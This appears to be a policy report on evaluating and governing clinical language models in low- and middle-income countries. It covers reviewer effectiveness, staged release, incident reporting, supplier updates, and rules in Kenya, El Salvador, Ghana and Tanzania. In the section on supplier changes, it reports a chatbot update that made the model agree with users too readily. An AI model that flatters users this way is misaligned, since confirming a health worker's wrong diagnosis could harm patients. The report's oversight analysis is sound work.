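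Good written answers may also fail to improve care. In Kano, health workers' plans barely improved after they read a model's advice. WHO therefore wants regulators to require randomised trials in real use, not just laboratory comparisons with existing data. It also recommends that developers and providers assess a model's effects on safety, ethics and human rights, and that an independent body audit the assessment before and after the model is introduced. These trials and audited assessments cost much more than marking 400 answers.

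### What a human reviewer needs

Many plans for using AI rely on a person to check its output. How much this helps depends on three things:

errors stopped = share of answers reviewed × share of errors recognised × share the reviewer can block

In a hypothetical example, a nurse supervisor has time to review half of a model's answers. Without a guideline, she recognises 40% of the errors she sees. She can only advise her colleagues, and they act on her objections half the time.

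| What the supervisor has | Answers reviewed | Errors recognised | Objections followed | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time she needs | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Also the current guideline | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Also authority to refuse | 50% | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| Also time for every answer | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

In all four cases the ministry could truthfully say that a human checks the model's answers, but the check stops 10% of errors in the first case and 80% in the last.

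Time is the most expensive of the three. If a service gives 200 answers a day and each takes 5 minutes to check, reviewing them all takes nearly 17 hours, or a full working day for two people. A ministry that can't afford this could have the reviewer check every answer that includes a drug dose and a random sample of the rest.

Moëll and Sand Aronsson give a hypothetical example of what can happen when doctors lack time to check a model's output. A model drafts a summary for a patient leaving hospital and lists a drug that the doctors had stopped. A junior doctor in a hurry skims the summary and signs it. The patient keeps taking the drug and ends up back in hospital.

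Reviewers need to check the model's output against a source independent of the model. South Africa's draft AI policy still contained invented references after several rounds of review, presumably because nobody looked them up. An official who finds a false reference also needs the power to delay publication, even if the minister has already announced a date.

Giving reviewers the authority to overrule a model without a source to check its advice against can do harm, because they may reject good advice, as clinical officers in Nairobi often did. WHO recommends training health workers to avoid automation bias and to understand a model's limits. Training may not be enough, since trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still did worse when the model's advice contained errors.

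The Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research, which has been working on the same problem for people who review evidence for ministries, brought experts together in Montreux, Switzerland, in September 2025. Epistemonikos Foundation's *Responsible artificial intelligence for health policy and systems research* (2025) describes three conditions that emerged: clear rules for building and evaluating tools, attention to equity, and less dependence on a few global platforms. Gabriel Rada, the foundation's director, said a model's summaries of studies are unreliable unless researchers use it within a rigorous method. His teams use AI to search for and select studies, but people make the final decisions.

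At a webinar held by the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research in February 2026, Heather Ames of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health explained how her team had brought machine learning into its reviews during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Alliance, managers gave staff protected time to experiment and accepted that some attempts would fail. This is one institute's experience in a rich country, and a planning unit with three staff would find it hard to spare the time. The Alliance is preparing a manual on responsible use, which could help most if it covers how much checking a small team can do.

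### Releasing a model in stages

A cautious first stage is to run the model without showing its answers to anyone treating patients. Researchers can then compare its advice with what clinicians did. Penda's software similarly recorded alerts for clinicians who could not see them. The model might next be used in five clinics, then fifty, with a decision to continue or stop after each stage.

Suppose a model seriously harms one patient in every 1,000 consultations. A first stage of 3,000 consultations would harm about three patients, with a 95% chance of harming at least one. Releasing the model everywhere in a network with 400,000 visits a year would harm about 400 patients a year. But starting small helps only if the clinics notice the harm, so they have to contact patients afterwards, which can be difficult, as Penda's low response rate showed.

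Penda's move from a safety review to a randomised trial is the best example of staged evaluation described here. A ministry can run a similar test cheaply by choosing at random which clinics receive the model first and comparing them with the clinics still waiting.

This kind of release is partly research, so it probably needs ethics approval. In September, WHO (2026) published recommendations on how ethics committees, regulators and funders should oversee health research that uses AI. The earlier guidance says nobody should test unapproved clinical models outside an authorised trial. Regulators may allow limited use under supervision (a "sandbox"), but WHO considers this suitable only where a country already regulates new health products and protects personal data. Many LMICs may therefore lack the institutions needed for a supervised release.

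WHO recommends that, once a model is in wide use, independent auditors publish results separately for groups such as older people and people with disabilities. In a country with several languages, it would make sense to report results by language as well.

### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting can shorten the time a model spends repeating a harmful error. A health worker reports the problem, someone investigates, and the ministry warns other clinics or switches the model off. A useful report would include the question, the answer, the date, the model version and what the health worker did next. Software can save most of this automatically, so the main resource needed is investigators' time.

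Voluntary reports probably miss most problems. Penda's staff filed about one safety report for every 3,300 visits, but doctors who reviewed an earlier version of the tool found potentially harmful advice in about one record in 13. The two figures measure different things, but a ministry should not treat few reports as proof of safety. Reviewing a random sample of answers every month would give a better estimate of how often problems occur.

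Errors can also affect several countries that use the same model. HealthAI, a non-profit agency in Geneva, runs a network of regulators that recently added Zambia, the Philippines and Brazil. Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* reported in July 2026 that the network was developing a shared early warning system for harmful events. Such a system could be very useful to a small country, which might otherwise see too few cases to recognise a pattern. There is no record yet of how well the system works.

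People will report more problems if they do not expect to be blamed. WHO wants the law to make it easier for injured patients to get compensation, without having to work out whether the developer, the supplier or the clinic was at fault. One option is a fund that pays without assigning fault. But patients can only claim if they know that a model influenced their treatment.

### When the supplier changes the model

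A ministry's test results apply to the version of the chatbot it tested. Moëll and Sand Aronsson point out that people who use a chatbot through an app often cannot tell which version they have, and that its abilities vary over time. They cite a change to one product's standing instructions that made it agree with users too readily. In a clinic, such a change could be dangerous because the chatbot would be more likely to confirm a health worker's wrong diagnosis.

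The opposite risk is that health systems, particularly in LMICs, come to depend on models that nobody properly maintains. WHO warned of this when it launched its guidance, according to Gavi's *AI risks in global health ‘must be accounted for’*.

A ministry can address both risks in its contract with the supplier. It could require 60 days' notice of any change, continued access to the old version during that time, and regular updates. WHO suggests using public purchasing to demand information about training data, risk assessments and outside audits. This could matter most in countries that have no AI law or no regulator able to enforce one. A small ministry may have little bargaining power with a large company, so countries might do better negotiating together.

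Retesting takes less work than the first test because the questions and reference answers already exist. If an update changes the substance of 60 answers out of 400, two clinicians who each spend 5 minutes per changed answer would need 10 hours between them. Someone first has to separate changes in substance from changes in wording. Another model could help with this if a person checks a sample of its work.

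User satisfaction cannot replace retesting a model after its supplier updates it. HelpMum's fine-tuning on vaccination tripled serious problems without lowering the physicians' preference scores, and an update could have the same effect.

Sometimes officials should withdraw a model. WHO's discussion paper recommends flexible rules that let them narrow a tool's use or retire it. Withdrawal is difficult if clinics have thrown away their printed guidelines and new staff have never worked without the model. It would be realistic if clinics kept a fallback and practised with it for a day every few months.

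### Rules in Kenya and three other countries

Kenya already has a law that covers some of these steps. The 2023 *Digital Health Act* makes the Digital Health Agency responsible for certifying digital health products "based on best practices and standards". In principle, the agency could require a local test before a clinic uses a language model.

The act also requires health-care providers to get consent before processing sensitive personal data, with some exceptions, and makes it an offence to share such data with an unauthorised party. This might apply to a nurse who pastes a patient's details into a free chatbot. The national health information system must log all activity within it, which would help investigators, but the log would not include conversations in a separate chatbot.

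Kenya's AI-specific rules are not yet law. The Artificial Intelligence Bill, which includes testing requirements, reached the Senate on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It would ban anyone from developing or operating a "high-risk" system without a commission's approval, with fines of up to 5 million shillings ($38,000) or up to three years in prison. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* (2026) lists health diagnostics among the bill's targets. According to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), the bill had its first reading on 2 April and is waiting for its second.

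Health professionals have tried to influence the bill. HELINA's *Kenya’s Health Sector Calls for Smarter AI Regulation* (2026) describes a submission to the Senate based partly on the association's small survey. The Star (2026) reported that in July the government also asked for public comments on a national AI policy that would give Kenya more control over its data.

Meanwhile, Kenya is expanding its use of AI in health care. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Moves to Put Artificial Intelligence in the Hands of Community Health* described a government plan in March to give AI tools to community health workers. Anguche (2026) reported in *Digital health shift puts AI, hospital technology on Kenya procurement agenda* that by September, health facilities were moving from pilots to wider use. On 21 November, Kenya's Ministry of Health announced that a senior official had met Anthropic, the US company that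 makes Claude, to discuss clinical decisions and disease surveillance. The statement stresses security, responsible use and national control of data, but names no test that a model would have to pass.

El Salvador has adopted an AI law and is testing tools that look for signs of lung disease, stroke and breast cancer in public hospitals. Administrators can also query national health databases in ordinary language, the Alliance reports. William Hoyos Arango of the health ministry told an Alliance webinar that officials should evaluate AI like any other health technology. For the database tool, this would mean checking its figures against those extracted by a statistician.

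Ghana is revising its 2023–2027 digital health strategy to include AI, with support from WHO and the UN Development Programme (WHO Regional Office for Africa, *WHO and UNDP support Ghana to integrate artificial intelligence*, 2026). *The policy framework for Artificial Intelligence in the Tanzanian health sector*, from Tanzania's Ministry of Health, offers guidance on bringing AI into care. Strategies and guidance can help officials who want to act, but they give patients little protection if a clinic ignores them. The same is true of the non-binding framework on AI in health that WHO and two other UN agencies launched in July 2026.

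### Money for models and money for testing

Donors and technology companies are paying for AI in health, but not always for what is scarce. *Sh13bn initiative targets global healthcare gaps through AI* (Njaaga) reports that an initiative involving Amazon Web Services will provide $100 million in AI and cloud computing over five years to support health services and research in underserved communities. At the Nairobi trial's price of 4 US cents per patient, $100 million would cover 2.5 billion consultations. The initiative will surely fund other things too, but the comparison suggests that computing is not the main obstacle to using language models in clinics. Free computing also does not cover the wages of clinicians who mark answers or telephone patients.

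Google's charitable arm and the Global Fund, which finances work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, are supporting a tool that checks the sound of a patient's cough for signs of tuberculosis. It was still being piloted in July 2026, Health Policy Watch reports. The tool is not a language model, but it needs local testing just as language models do.

Living Goods and CARE, two organisations that work with community health programmes, argue that governments should fund data, standards and oversight before expanding the use of AI. *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that participants at a meeting during the 2026 World Health Assembly blamed poor data and systems that cannot exchange information for keeping AI projects small. Better data would also help a ministry even if it never bought an AI model. Donors could help by setting aside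 part of each AI grant for testing and follow-up.

### How much testing to require

Testing delays any benefit. Suppose a network with 400,000 visits a year waits six months to adopt a tool like AI Consult. If the trial's best estimate of 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients is right, the delay results in 1,000 additional failures. The trial's range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more, so the delay could result in up to 2,600 additional failures or prevent up to 200. Nobody can know which without more testing, but a staged release would let some patients receive any benefit in the meantime.

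Strict rules can also favour large companies. Ricardo Baptista Leite, who heads HealthAI, told Health Policy Watch that small firms "don't stand a chance" if every country has different rules. WHO's experts worried that if all models had to be assessed, perhaps only the largest companies could comply. This could keep out a local developer whose model handles Hausa better than American models do. If regulators demanded proof that patients recover better, a trial might need about 139,000 people, which almost no developer could manage.

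Releasing a model without testing it shifts the risk to patients, who often do not know that a model is involved and may have no way to claim compensation. According to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, a WHO forum with participants from 105 countries concluded that governments should judge progress by how ready they are to govern AI, not by how fast they deploy it. That standard is sensible for a tool that chooses drugs, but it would be excessive for one that drafts appointment reminders.

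To reduce the burden of testing, one country's regulator could test a model's medical knowledge and security, and regulators elsewhere could accept the results. Each country would then test only what differs locally, such as languages, national guidelines and available drugs. For tools that advise on treatment, a few weeks of local testing followed by a staged release seems a reasonable minimum, with larger trials when donors or several governments can share the cost.

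Rules for approving clinic tools would not protect a mother who asks a free chatbot about her child's fever. WHO's guidance quotes a regulator who thinks general models are unlikely to count as medical devices if their developers make no medical claims for them. If approving clinic tools takes years, health workers may turn to free chatbots too. A ministry could run its 400 questions on the most popular chatbots as well and publish the results in the languages its people speak.
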